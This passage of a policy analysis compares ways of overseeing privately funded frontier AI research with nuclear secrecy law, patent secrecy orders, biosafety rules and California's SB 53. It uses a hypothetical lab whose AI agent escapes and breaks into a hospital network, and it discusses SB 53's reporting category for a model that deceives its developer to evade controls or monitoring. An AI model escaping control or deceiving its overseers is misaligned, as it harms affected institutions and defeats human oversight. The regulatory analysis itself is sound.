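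The example lab would have a better argument than Monsanto, because it isn't asking for permission to sell anything. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers must give up property. Doing research on one's own computers seems no more of a special benefit than selling raisins. But a trade secret keeps most of its value if the inspector who reads it doesn't disclose it. Even if the inspections were a taking, the usual remedy would be compensation, so they could continue.

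The more practical worry is that the secrets would leak. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, but that penalty is small compared with the value of a frontier model. Members of Congress have constitutional immunity for what they reveal in debate. Government computers are also vulnerable. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people.

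A law can reduce this risk by leaving the most valuable material at the lab. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the department collect the weights of every covered model, which would make the department's computers a very attractive target. Inspectors could instead run tests on the lab's machines and take only the results. Legislators need to know that an agent escaped and what the lab did about it, but not how the lab trained the agent.

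### Small labs and computing thresholds

Hot Air published a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic would burden companies far from the frontier because it sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, about 1 per cent of what today's leading models take. At the prices assumed for the example lab, a run that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and a company with that much to spend can also afford to file a report. Anthropic's June framework would use revenue and spending tests to exempt small companies.

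A higher threshold misses developers who need less computing. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continues, another lab could match the example lab's model about 13 months later with fewer than 10^26 operations, and so fall outside the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A lab could also start from a model that someone else had released and improve it with little additional computing. When Anthropic endorsed a California bill with a 10^26 threshold in 2025, it conceded that the threshold might not cover some powerful models.

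The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require Congress to approve any new definition, which could take years. The Sanders-Casar bill would adjust its threshold annually. OpenAI would instead measure the model itself, using perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a score of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Testing the model would catch a capable one even if it was cheap to train. But a lab could keep its model below the capability threshold by testing it on text it predicts badly, unless an outsider chose the text and ran the test.

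A lab can estimate how much computing a model will need before training begins, which is too early to test the model's abilities. Computing therefore suits registration, where the developer of a harmless model would only have to complete a form and perhaps receive a visit. It is a poor reason for halting a project, because two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do. An agency would need test results to make that decision, and it could get them in time only if the lab had already registered.

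## What the government could control in nuclear research it did not pay for

The bills described above would impose duties on anyone building an AI model, whoever pays for it. Nuclear law has similarly restricted certain information since 1946, no matter who produces it, so it is a good test of whether a statute can replace the leverage that contracts give the government over secret research. The government stopped a private company from sharing a discovery, even among its own staff. But government lawyers doubted that the law covered this, and officials went back to using contracts.

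### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and a category of secrets called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 version of the Act, which is still in force, the category covers all data on atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information stays in the category until the government removes it.

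People often call Restricted Data "born classified" because, unlike other government secrets, it is secret without an official deciding to classify it. Suppose a physicist who has never worked for the government thinks of a new bomb design at home. The government reads the Act to mean that her notes are secret as soon as she writes them. A court can forbid her to publish them, and she could go to prison for sharing them if she has reason to believe that someone will use them to harm the United States or help another country.

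The 1954 Act also gave officials a way to learn about private work. Anyone who made an invention useful in atomic energy had to report it to the AEC or apply for a patent within 90 days. This requirement applied even if the inventor had no customer.

It was less clear that Congress had meant to cover private research. In 1947 the Attorney General told the AEC that Congress probably had, but suggested an amendment to remove the doubt, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Congress never passed one. The question hardly mattered in the 1950s, because companies got their nuclear secrets from the AEC under contracts or permits that required them to follow its rules.

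### Access permits and private centrifuges

A company generally needs a sponsor before it can hold classified information, but an access permit lets it use Restricted Data in its own business without a government contract. The current rules are in Part 725 of title 10 of the federal regulations. The company must show that it has a use for the information, get clearances for its staff, and follow a separate rule on protecting what it receives.

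Under a permit, a company accepts controls in return for data. The AEC discovered the limits of this arrangement in 1960, when several American companies considered research on the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the uranium-235 that bombs and most reactors need. The AEC feared that centrifuges would let other countries enrich uranium cheaply in small, easily hidden plants.

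AEC staff first proposed giving the companies the agency's centrifuge data if the companies shared their own results and licensed their inventions to the government for a royalty. But the staff noticed that a company could avoid these terms by declining the data. The final rule, which took effect in April 1961, therefore applied to private centrifuge work whether or not the company wanted anything from the AEC.

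By 1964 the AEC's contractors were well ahead of the private companies. AEC staff proposed to stop giving the companies government centrifuge data and to let them continue alone under stricter controls. The AEC may have had good security reasons for this, but it was also restricting the rivals of its own program.

The stricter controls were to come from a new rule, Part 26, which would have required anyone sharing privately produced Restricted Data to get the AEC's permission. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected in 1965 that controlling private data was such a drastic step that he would have expected Congress to mention it explicitly. The department later accepted the rule on condition that the AEC remove the references to criminal penalties, but the New York City Bar Association still thought it unconstitutional. When AEC lawyers narrowed the definitions in response to complaints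 that the rule was vague, their colleagues warned that the narrower wording would let secrets out. The commissioners put the rule off again in January 1969 and never issued it.

### The order to stop work on laser fusion

Later that year the AEC faced the kind of case Part 26 was meant for. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, advised both the government and KMS Industries, a company founded by the engineer Kip Siegel. In 1968 the AEC sent him to a conference in Novosibirsk, in the Soviet Union. European and Soviet scientists there were trying to heat hydrogen with lasers until its nuclei fused and released energy.

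On his return, Brueckner calculated what would happen if a laser struck a tiny sphere of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. He told the historian Alex Wellerstein that, in his calculation, the surface boiled off and the pressure crushed the rest of the sphere, whereas he had expected the light only to heat the fuel (Wellerstein, 2008, *Interview of Keith Brueckner*). Compressed fuel burns much faster, and from his figures, one kilojoule of laser light, roughly the energy needed to lift a heavy man by a metre, seemed enough to ignite it.

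Hydrogen bombs also work by compressing their fuel, and Brueckner knew this because he had advised the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. When he and Siegel took the idea to the AEC in 1969, an official advised them to protect it with patents. The AEC then sent their patent applications to its weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, where they caused alarm. That summer the AEC's head of security went to a secret military meeting in Florida that Brueckner was attending and told him the work was classified and had to stop.

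Such an order can halt a project even though the law mainly restricts communication. Brueckner could hardly build a fusion laboratory without telling engineers what to build. Siegel's lawyers soon got permission for Brueckner to continue, but only if he worked alone.

Siegel and Brueckner appealed to the commissioners. In February 1970 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, agreed to let private work resume if KMS treated it as classified and matched the security of the government laboratories. Brueckner's papers also suggest that everyone on the project had to be an American citizen with no past work on military lasers, but Brueckner did not remember these conditions when Wellerstein asked about them.

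Without Part 26, the AEC controlled private work of this kind through no-cost contracts, in which the government pays nothing and the company promises to follow the government's security rules, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. The AEC had used these contracts in the 1950s, but its general counsel had since argued that it would be "very unorthodox" to make private people sign them, because a government should issue rules rather than negotiate them. The Atomic Energy Act gave companies a strong reason to sign, but the AEC still wanted a signed contract.

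KMS was not a purely private case, because the government had paid for Brueckner's first calculations and he had known weapons secrets for 15 years. Chet Holifield, a senior member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, complained that a company might profit from taxpayer-funded research. A company whose scientists had never worked for the government would have had a stronger argument against the order.

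### KMS Fusion and the government laboratories

Siegel sold parts of KMS Industries to pay for a new company, KMS Fusion, which opened a laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 1971. The British company Burmah Oil also invested. Brueckner took leave from his university to join KMS Fusion, which eventually had about 40 scientists. Siegel promised fusion power within a few years.

The government laboratories were working on the same problem. John Nuckolls at Livermore had been developing an almost identical idea since about 1960, but it was so secret that Brueckner did not know about it. James Tuck of Los Alamos accused Brueckner of stealing the idea. Brueckner rejected this, though he conceded to Wellerstein that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb might have influenced his design. Even in 2008 he was unsure whether the laboratories had been first, but Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, was certain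 they had.

Secrecy gave the laboratories an advantage in this dispute. In September 1972 Nuckolls and three colleagues described laser compression in the journal *Nature*. Brueckner had no warning of the article, and it upset him because it included points that the classification rules had kept out of his own earlier papers. He did not blame Nuckolls, but Nuckolls worked for the AEC's own laboratory and was better placed to get his results declassified.

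KMS obtained its first fusion neutrons on 1 May 1974, and Siegel announced the result to shareholders on 13 May. It was the first published success for laser compression. But the shots produced at most about 300,000 neutrons. If each came from the fusion of one deuterium and one tritium nucleus, the reactions released less than a millionth of a joule, while KMS had bought the laser to deliver about 1,000 joules.

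The AEC had asked Livermore to check Brueckner's figures with a secret computer program. The program predicted about a thousandth of the performance he expected, close to what KMS later measured. KMS did not know about this check, which might have warned its investors that the company's laser was far too weak. Brueckner later agreed that he had underestimated the energy needed by a factor of about a thousand. Livermore used just over two million joules of laser light when it achieved ignition in December 2022.

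Brueckner returned to his university in the autumn of 1974. Siegel went to Washington to ask for public money, and in March 1975 he had a fatal stroke while testifying to Congress. His life insurance kept the company going until the government gave it a contract. KMS had received $22 million in federal funds by February 1978, and became mainly a supplier of fuel pellets to the government's fusion program. It had tried to develop fusion without a sponsor, but depended on government money for most of its existence. It lost that funding in 1990 and closed.

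In the 2008 interview, Brueckner remembered the AEC as strict but reasonable and Seaborg as fair, and he thought they had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that the letters from the time give a different impression. The letters are probably better evidence of how the company felt, since Brueckner was looking back almost 40 years and had stayed close to the government laboratories in that time. His estimate of the delay is plausible if it covers only the time from the order to Seaborg's decision, but it leaves out the disadvantage of competing with laboratories that could read his patent applications while he could not read their research.

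### SILEX

In the 1990s, the Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The American enrichment company USEC paid for part of the work. Both companies were private, although USEC had belonged to the US government until 1998.

By then the Department of Energy had inherited the AEC's power over Restricted Data and had a rule of the kind the AEC never managed to issue. The rule allows the department to classify privately produced information as Restricted Data, but requires it to announce each decision in the Federal Register without revealing the secret. In June 2001 the department used the rule to classify parts of the SILEX process. Australia also classified the technology, under an agreement between the two governments. Without that agreement, the department would have had little authority over a laboratory in Sydney.

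Development of SILEX continued after the government classified it. General Electric bought the commercial rights in 2006, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the company's joint venture with Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina. The NRC examined the plant's safety under separate licensing laws. The American Physical Society had asked the NRC to make applicants for enrichment plants assess the risk that their technology would help other countries build bombs. The NRC refused, so the developer did not have to assess whether building the plant would spread technology that the government treated as too dangerous to publish.

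### Secrecy orders on private patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret when someone applies for a patent on it. Patent examiners compare each application with lists of sensitive subjects and show any that match to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then receives no patent and risks a $10,000 fine or two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

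In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 to the defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications placed under secrecy orders, 200 already carried classification markings when they arrived, usually because the inventor worked for the government or one of its contractors. The other 43, about one in every 2,500 applications received, had no such markings.

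The House Committee on Government Operations strongly criticized the system. Congress had never explained why it was needed in peacetime, no court had ever reviewed whether a particular order was justified, and senior officials had delegated their decisions to officials far below them. The committee called inventors' right to claim compensation "more illusory than real"; they had filed only about one claim for every thousand orders requested by the armed services' patent board.

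David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, developed a rubber-based explosive and gave the Navy a sample to test. In 1956 he received a secrecy order, which ended his negotiations with a miners' union that was going to finance production. The government lifted the order a year later. It had sent the test results to 43 laboratories and contractors but not to Moore, who learned only after 19 years that the test had gone well.

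The example lab could avoid this law by relying on trade secrecy and never applying for a patent. The government has sometimes made the same choice. In 1937 an Army board decided that two inventions by the codebreaker William Friedman were too important for even a secret patent application.

### The attempt to control cryptography

Cryptography, the science of codes, is more like AI than nuclear physics is, because its researchers need only mathematics and computers. By the late 1970s, university researchers were publishing work that worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government.

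In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device. He learned of it by telephone, with several students in the room. The order required him to report who already had his work, though his department might have sent copies to anyone who asked. The government withdrew the order in June, after newspapers reported the story. The NSA's director later said Davida would not have received the order if he had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. The agency then began requiring a board of senior staff to approve requests for secrecy orders.

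NSA officials had also told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave them control over cryptographic work. The House Committee on Government Operations found no law or policy to support the claim, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas about codes were born classified. The State Department could still require a licence to export such ideas, but in May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required prior approval to disclose ideas developed by private researchers. The government kept that opinion from the public for almost two years and failed to share it with a group of academics who were discussing voluntary limits on publication with the NSA.

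### The *Progressive* case

No higher court has decided whether the government can constitutionally control privately produced Restricted Data. The closest one came was in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The reporter, Howard Morland, had worked from published sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. He wanted to show that official secrecy about the bomb was pointless.

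The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

Courts almost never allow the government to block a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But an earlier decision had suggested exceptions, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb was dangerous enough to justify another exception. The magazine argued that anyone could find the same facts in public sources, and that nobody could know which nuclear facts were still secret. Warren replied that the article contained important concepts he could not find in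 print, and that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad.

An appeals court heard the case on 13 September. Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, had set out much the same information in a letter to newspapers and members of Congress. Another Wisconsin newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day and never prosecuted anyone. *The Progressive* had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs.

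One preliminary ruling by a trial judge is weak authority. It suggests that courts may accept some control over private information if the danger is extreme and specific, but a general ban on discussing AI research would be much harder to defend than a ban on publishing a bomb design. The House Committee on Government Operations withheld judgment on the case because it was waiting for court documents. At its hearings, Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the government relied on the threat of the law rather than the law itself. An Energy Department lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true".

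McCloskey also described how secrecy could protect the department from criticism. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the department was misusing its classification powers. The department classified their letter and declassified it only a day before a House hearing on the subject.

### Who could know, and whether it was safe

These laws gave the government some power to learn about private research and, in the case of KMS, enough to halt it. But officials used that power to decide who could know about the research. The laws did not require them to consider whether the work might hurt anyone, and a company that kept its secrets well had met its duties under them.

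KMS's fuel contained tritium, which is radioactive. After the company failed, its building stood abandoned for almost two years. Pipes froze and burst, and the flooding spread contamination, so the Department of Energy had to bring in a team from Livermore to clean it up. Secrecy rules could not have prevented this. The government had separate safety rules for radioactive materials, but the company had not closed the site as those rules required.

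The AEC was also a poor choice of regulator because it built weapons, ran laboratories and owned uranium enrichment plants while controlling what private companies could do in the same fields. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its safety work to the NRC. But most of the power over Restricted Data went to the part of the government that runs the laboratories, now the Department of Energy. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the same department test private AI models. The department's laboratories also do AI research, so a developer could reasonably ask who would read its code.

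### Whether AI research could be born secret

AI is not one of the three subjects of Restricted Data, and the general classification order does not cover the example lab's research either. But if the lab's model produced a new nuclear weapon design, the design would probably be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen, even if no person had thought of it. The lab's method of training the model would still not be Restricted Data.

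If Congress created a similar category for research on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the example lab's 80 employees might need clearances, and the government could forbid them to discuss their results with one another, as it once did with Brueckner. This would give the government a stronger power to halt the lab's work than any it has now.

But the lab already keeps its research secret, so such a law would mostly require what it does anyway. It would also give the lab a legal reason to refuse questions. If its agent broke into a hospital's network, the lab could tell the hospital that the details were classified. An employee who warned a journalist would risk prison rather than a lawsuit. Congress would have trouble defining what the law covers, the problem that defeated Part 26, since a broad definition would cover harmless university research and a narrow one would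 miss new methods.

The duty to report inventions is a more useful precedent. A similar law could require an AI developer to tell the government when its model has acquired a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks. It would apply to the example lab even though the lab has no customers, and it would not require anyone to classify the research. The deadline for reporting would have to be shorter than 90 days, because the lab could nearly finish training its next model in that time.

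## Biology research: rules tied to funding and rules tied to the activity

Private companies do much of America's biological research. Some US rules on this research apply only to organisations that take federal money, while others apply to anyone who holds a dangerous microbe. A laboratory that a city official discovered in a California warehouse in 2022 had escaped both kinds.

### The NIH Guidelines

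In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Under the NIH Guidelines, an institution needs a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two outsiders. The committee reviews experiments and decides what containment they need, and NIH must approve a few of the riskiest. If NIH supports any recombinant DNA work at an institution, the Guidelines cover all such work there, whoever pays for it. NIH can suspend or end the funding of an institution that breaks the Guidelines.

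The Guidelines therefore reach further than a defence contract, which gives officials no right to see a company's other research. But a company with no NIH money has no duty to follow them. NIH invites such companies to register a biosafety committee and offers to protect their trade secrets. A company might accept because it hopes for a grant later or wants to be able to show it was careful if someone sues.

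There seem to be no reliable figures on how many companies comply. NIH can count the companies that register a committee, but it has no list of those that do not. GAO reported in 2009 that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed this gap locally in 1977, after a dispute over a planned Harvard laboratory, by making the NIH Guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including private companies. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away. The city could act quickly because NIH had already written the safety standard. AI research has no comparable federal standard that a legislature could extend to private labs.

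### Research on people

The Common Rule, the main set of federal rules on research with human subjects, is also tied to funding. About 20 federal agencies apply it to research they conduct or support. It requires a review board to check that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will give informed consent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar requirements for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. Federal law generally doesn't require a company with no federal grant and no such product to seek a review, although Maryland has applied the federal standard to all research on people in the state since 2002.

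For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the number of cheerful and gloomy posts it showed to about 689,000 users, to test whether this affected the mood of their own posts. It did not ask for their specific consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its review board did not need to assess the study because Facebook had run the experiment. The journal that published the results in 2014 later expressed concern, but accepted that a private company was not obliged to follow the Common Rule. Facebook then set up its own review process.

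The example lab could run similar experiments, perhaps to measure how well its model persuades people. It publishes nothing, so it would not have to answer a journal's questions either.

### Policies on risky pathogen research

From 2012, US federal policy required extra review of seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed microbes and toxins if the government paid for the work. A few years later, scientists at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered by mail for about $100,000. The American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals funded the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the same method could recreate smallpox. The US policy did not apply because the work took place in Canada without US government money, and horsepox was not on the list.

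In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier policies. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society through outcomes such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, or rebuilding an extinct one. Researchers who find that their work may meet the definition must stop immediately and tell their funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

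Universities and companies that receive federal life-science money must also report privately funded projects of this kind to their main funding agency every year. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. Not doing so may count against an institution that later seeks federal money, but that would not deter a company that never intends to apply. The U.S. government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute.

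The policy also allows most purely computational research. If an AI model designed a more dangerous virus, the restrictions would normally apply only once a federally funded researcher proposed to make the virus.

### The select agent regulations

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying in his order. Congress regulated transfers of dangerous microbes the next year, and regulated possession after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001.

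Select agents are microbes and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin, that the federal government lists because they could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. With narrow exceptions, anyone who wants to hold one must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The application names the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before approval and usually every three years after that, sometimes without warning. The FBI checks each person's records for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. A private company can therefore have its staff vetted without a government sponsor, although the check is much narrower than the one for a security clearance.

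The regulations also cover the safety of the research, which the rules on secret nuclear data did not. Officials must approve certain experiments in advance, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. They can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, without which it cannot lawfully work with the agents. An organisation can face a civil fine of $500,000 or more for a violation, and a person who knowingly holds a select agent without registration risks up to five years in prison.

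The latest annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program covers 2024. At the end of that year the program had 230 registered organisations, 17 per cent of them commercial. During the year it carried out 196 inspections, referred one organisation to investigators for a possible fine, and notified the FBI of 14 security matters. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations. Since it began in 2003, the program has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness among the public, from work in regulated laboratories.

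The small number of penalties could mean that laboratories obey the rules or that inspectors are lenient. The safety record also depends on laboratories reporting their own accidents, and Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, exposed the case in 2007 with a request under the state's public records law. The CDC then halted all the university's work with select agents, and the university paid $1 million in 2008. The government did not need a contract to stop the research, but it learned of the infection through a records law that does not cover private companies.

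### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found workers in lab coats, refrigerators, and vials of what looked like biological samples. The occupant was Prestige Biotech, a company that dealt in pregnancy and COVID-19 tests.

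Officials eventually found thousands of vials, some unlabeled and others labeled in code. The labels they could read listed HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and COVID-19, among others. They also found nearly 1,000 genetically engineered mice, many dead or in poor condition, and a freezer labeled "Ebola". The man in charge, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen living under a false name. A Canadian court had ordered him to pay C$330 million for stealing American technology.

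Local officials told a House committee that the CDC had refused for months to help and had sometimes hung up on them. The FBI had closed its inquiry because it believed the warehouse held no weapons of mass destruction. The CDC inspected the warehouse in May 2023, after the local congressman intervened. Its inspectors found no evidence of select agents, but they relied on labels and documents and did not test the samples. The county then had the samples destroyed, so nobody can now determine what many of the vials contained.

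In findings published in November 2023, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party concluded that unknown laboratories were a serious threat and that the case had exposed dangerous gaps in the rules on pathogens. The committee could not establish what the samples were for, and it criticised the CDC for not testing them. The CDC replied that the committee had misdescribed its conduct and its legal authority to investigate and seize samples. The committee's main concern was China, and the case still influences debate about China. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* describes it as a reason for Washington's increased scrutiny of Chinese-run laboratories.

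The table shows why most of the rules missed the laboratory.

| Rule | What brings it into force | Effect at Reedley |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | NIH support for recombinant DNA research | None, because the company had no grant |
| Pathogen research policies | Federal research money | None, for the same reason |
| Select agent regulations | Possession of a listed agent | None, because the company had not registered and the readable labels named no listed agent |
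| Animal Welfare Act | Research on covered animals | None, because the Act excludes mice bred for research |
| Medical device law | Making or selling tests | Zhu's arrest in October 2023 |
| City building code | Use of a building in the city | Discovery |

HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and ordinary COVID-19 samples are not on the select agent list, although all four diseases kill people. If the freezer did contain Ebola, the company was committing a crime. But the program inspects registered laboratories and has no routine way to find unregistered ones, so even a strict rule tied to the activity depends on someone noticing the activity.

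Prosecutors charged Zhu over the company's test kits, not the pathogens. The example lab sells nothing, and a building inspector would see only desks and computers there.

### Federal plans for research without federal money

President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (May 2025) gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research that has no federal funding. They also had to draft legislation for any powers they lacked. Earlier policies had not covered such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The deadline passed in November 2025, and the July 2026 policy still leaves the subject for a working group to explore.

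The order also called for better screening of synthetic DNA. Laboratories send a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Many suppliers voluntarily check whether an order matches a known pathogen and whether the customer is legitimate. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that his company and others do this under a shared protocol, but that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order. He has a commercial interest in making his competitors bear the same costs, but there is independent evidence of a problem. In a test reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which is a select agent when assembled.

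On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on nucleic acid synthesis screening, which covers both DNA and RNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main provisions. Recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), and report suspicious orders. Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years, and those who falsely claim to comply can face a case under the False Claims Act.

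Private laboratories can still buy from uncertified suppliers. The policy might reach these laboratories indirectly, because a supplier that wants university customers must set up a screening system and may decide to use it for every customer. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that suppliers are not required to do this, and that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

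王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports criticism from several American scientists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that a terrorist could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will have the money to test the screening systems as required.

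Congress could extend screening to every customer. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to carry out screening, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the political momentum partly to support from both parties and the industry, but warns of congressional gridlock and of companies gaining too much influence over their regulator.

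### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Officials list dangerous pathogens by name, usually after scientists understand what they do, so a company can tell from its own inventory whether it must register. Each newly trained AI model is new, and even its developer may not know that it can help to make a weapon until someone tests it. If a law required registration only of models with known dangerous abilities, a lab that did little testing would be less likely to have to register. Proposals to register large training runs avoid this problem by basing the requirement on the amount of computing used.

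Lists also work badly for new organisms, which is partly why biology policy is moving towards judging what an organism or sequence can do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a federal standard requiring suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Less than two weeks before the requirement was due to take effect, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The test in the July policy on pathogen research is similarly whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Virologists can often judge this from decades of work on related viruses, but AI researchers have a much shorter record for predicting what their next model will be able to do.

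Microbes are also easier to track than AI models. Registered laboratories can check their freezers against an inventory, and most of the nine losses of select agents in 2024 turned out to be record-keeping problems. A similar check at the example lab would not reveal that someone had copied its model, because the original would still be there.

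## How current AI laws apply to a lab with no revenue and no release

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating developers of the largest AI models. Whether these laws apply depends on how much computing power a developer uses in training, whoever pays for it, so they cover the example lab. But most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold, but its rules for general-purpose models mainly cover models that a company supplies to others.

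### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), creates two tiers of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

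The example lab's training run makes it a frontier developer, but not a large one, because investors' money is not revenue. The law does not define gross revenue, so the state might argue that interest on the lab's savings counts. Even then, $5 billion at 4 per cent would earn only $200 million a year, too little to make the lab a large developer.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, but the example lab does not have to. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. The framework must cover the company's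 internal use of its models and the security of models it has not released.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when access is given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The example lab could therefore let outside researchers test its model for years without publishing a report.

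Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty best fits the example lab, which uses its model only internally, but the lab is exempt because it has no revenue.

The duty to report critical safety incidents does apply to the lab. The lab must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

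The lab must report critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that causes death or injury. It would have to file a report if its escaped agent caused a hospital patient's death, but probably not if the hospital lost only its records. Theft of the model also counts only if someone is hurt. The one kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

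A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law does not limit this rule to public statements, so it could cover a private presentation to investors. Like securities law, it allows the lab to say nothing.

Enforcement of both duties is weak. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but only from a large frontier developer. If the example lab hid the patient's death, it would break the law without risking a penalty under that section. The attorney general might instead use California's general unfair competition law, which allows injunctions and penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. A court might not accept this, since the legislature chose to penalise only large developers. The AI law's whistleblower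 protection does cover staff at smaller developers, who can enforce it in court themselves.

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a government sponsor could free a lab from some of its state duties.

### When an investor's revenue counts

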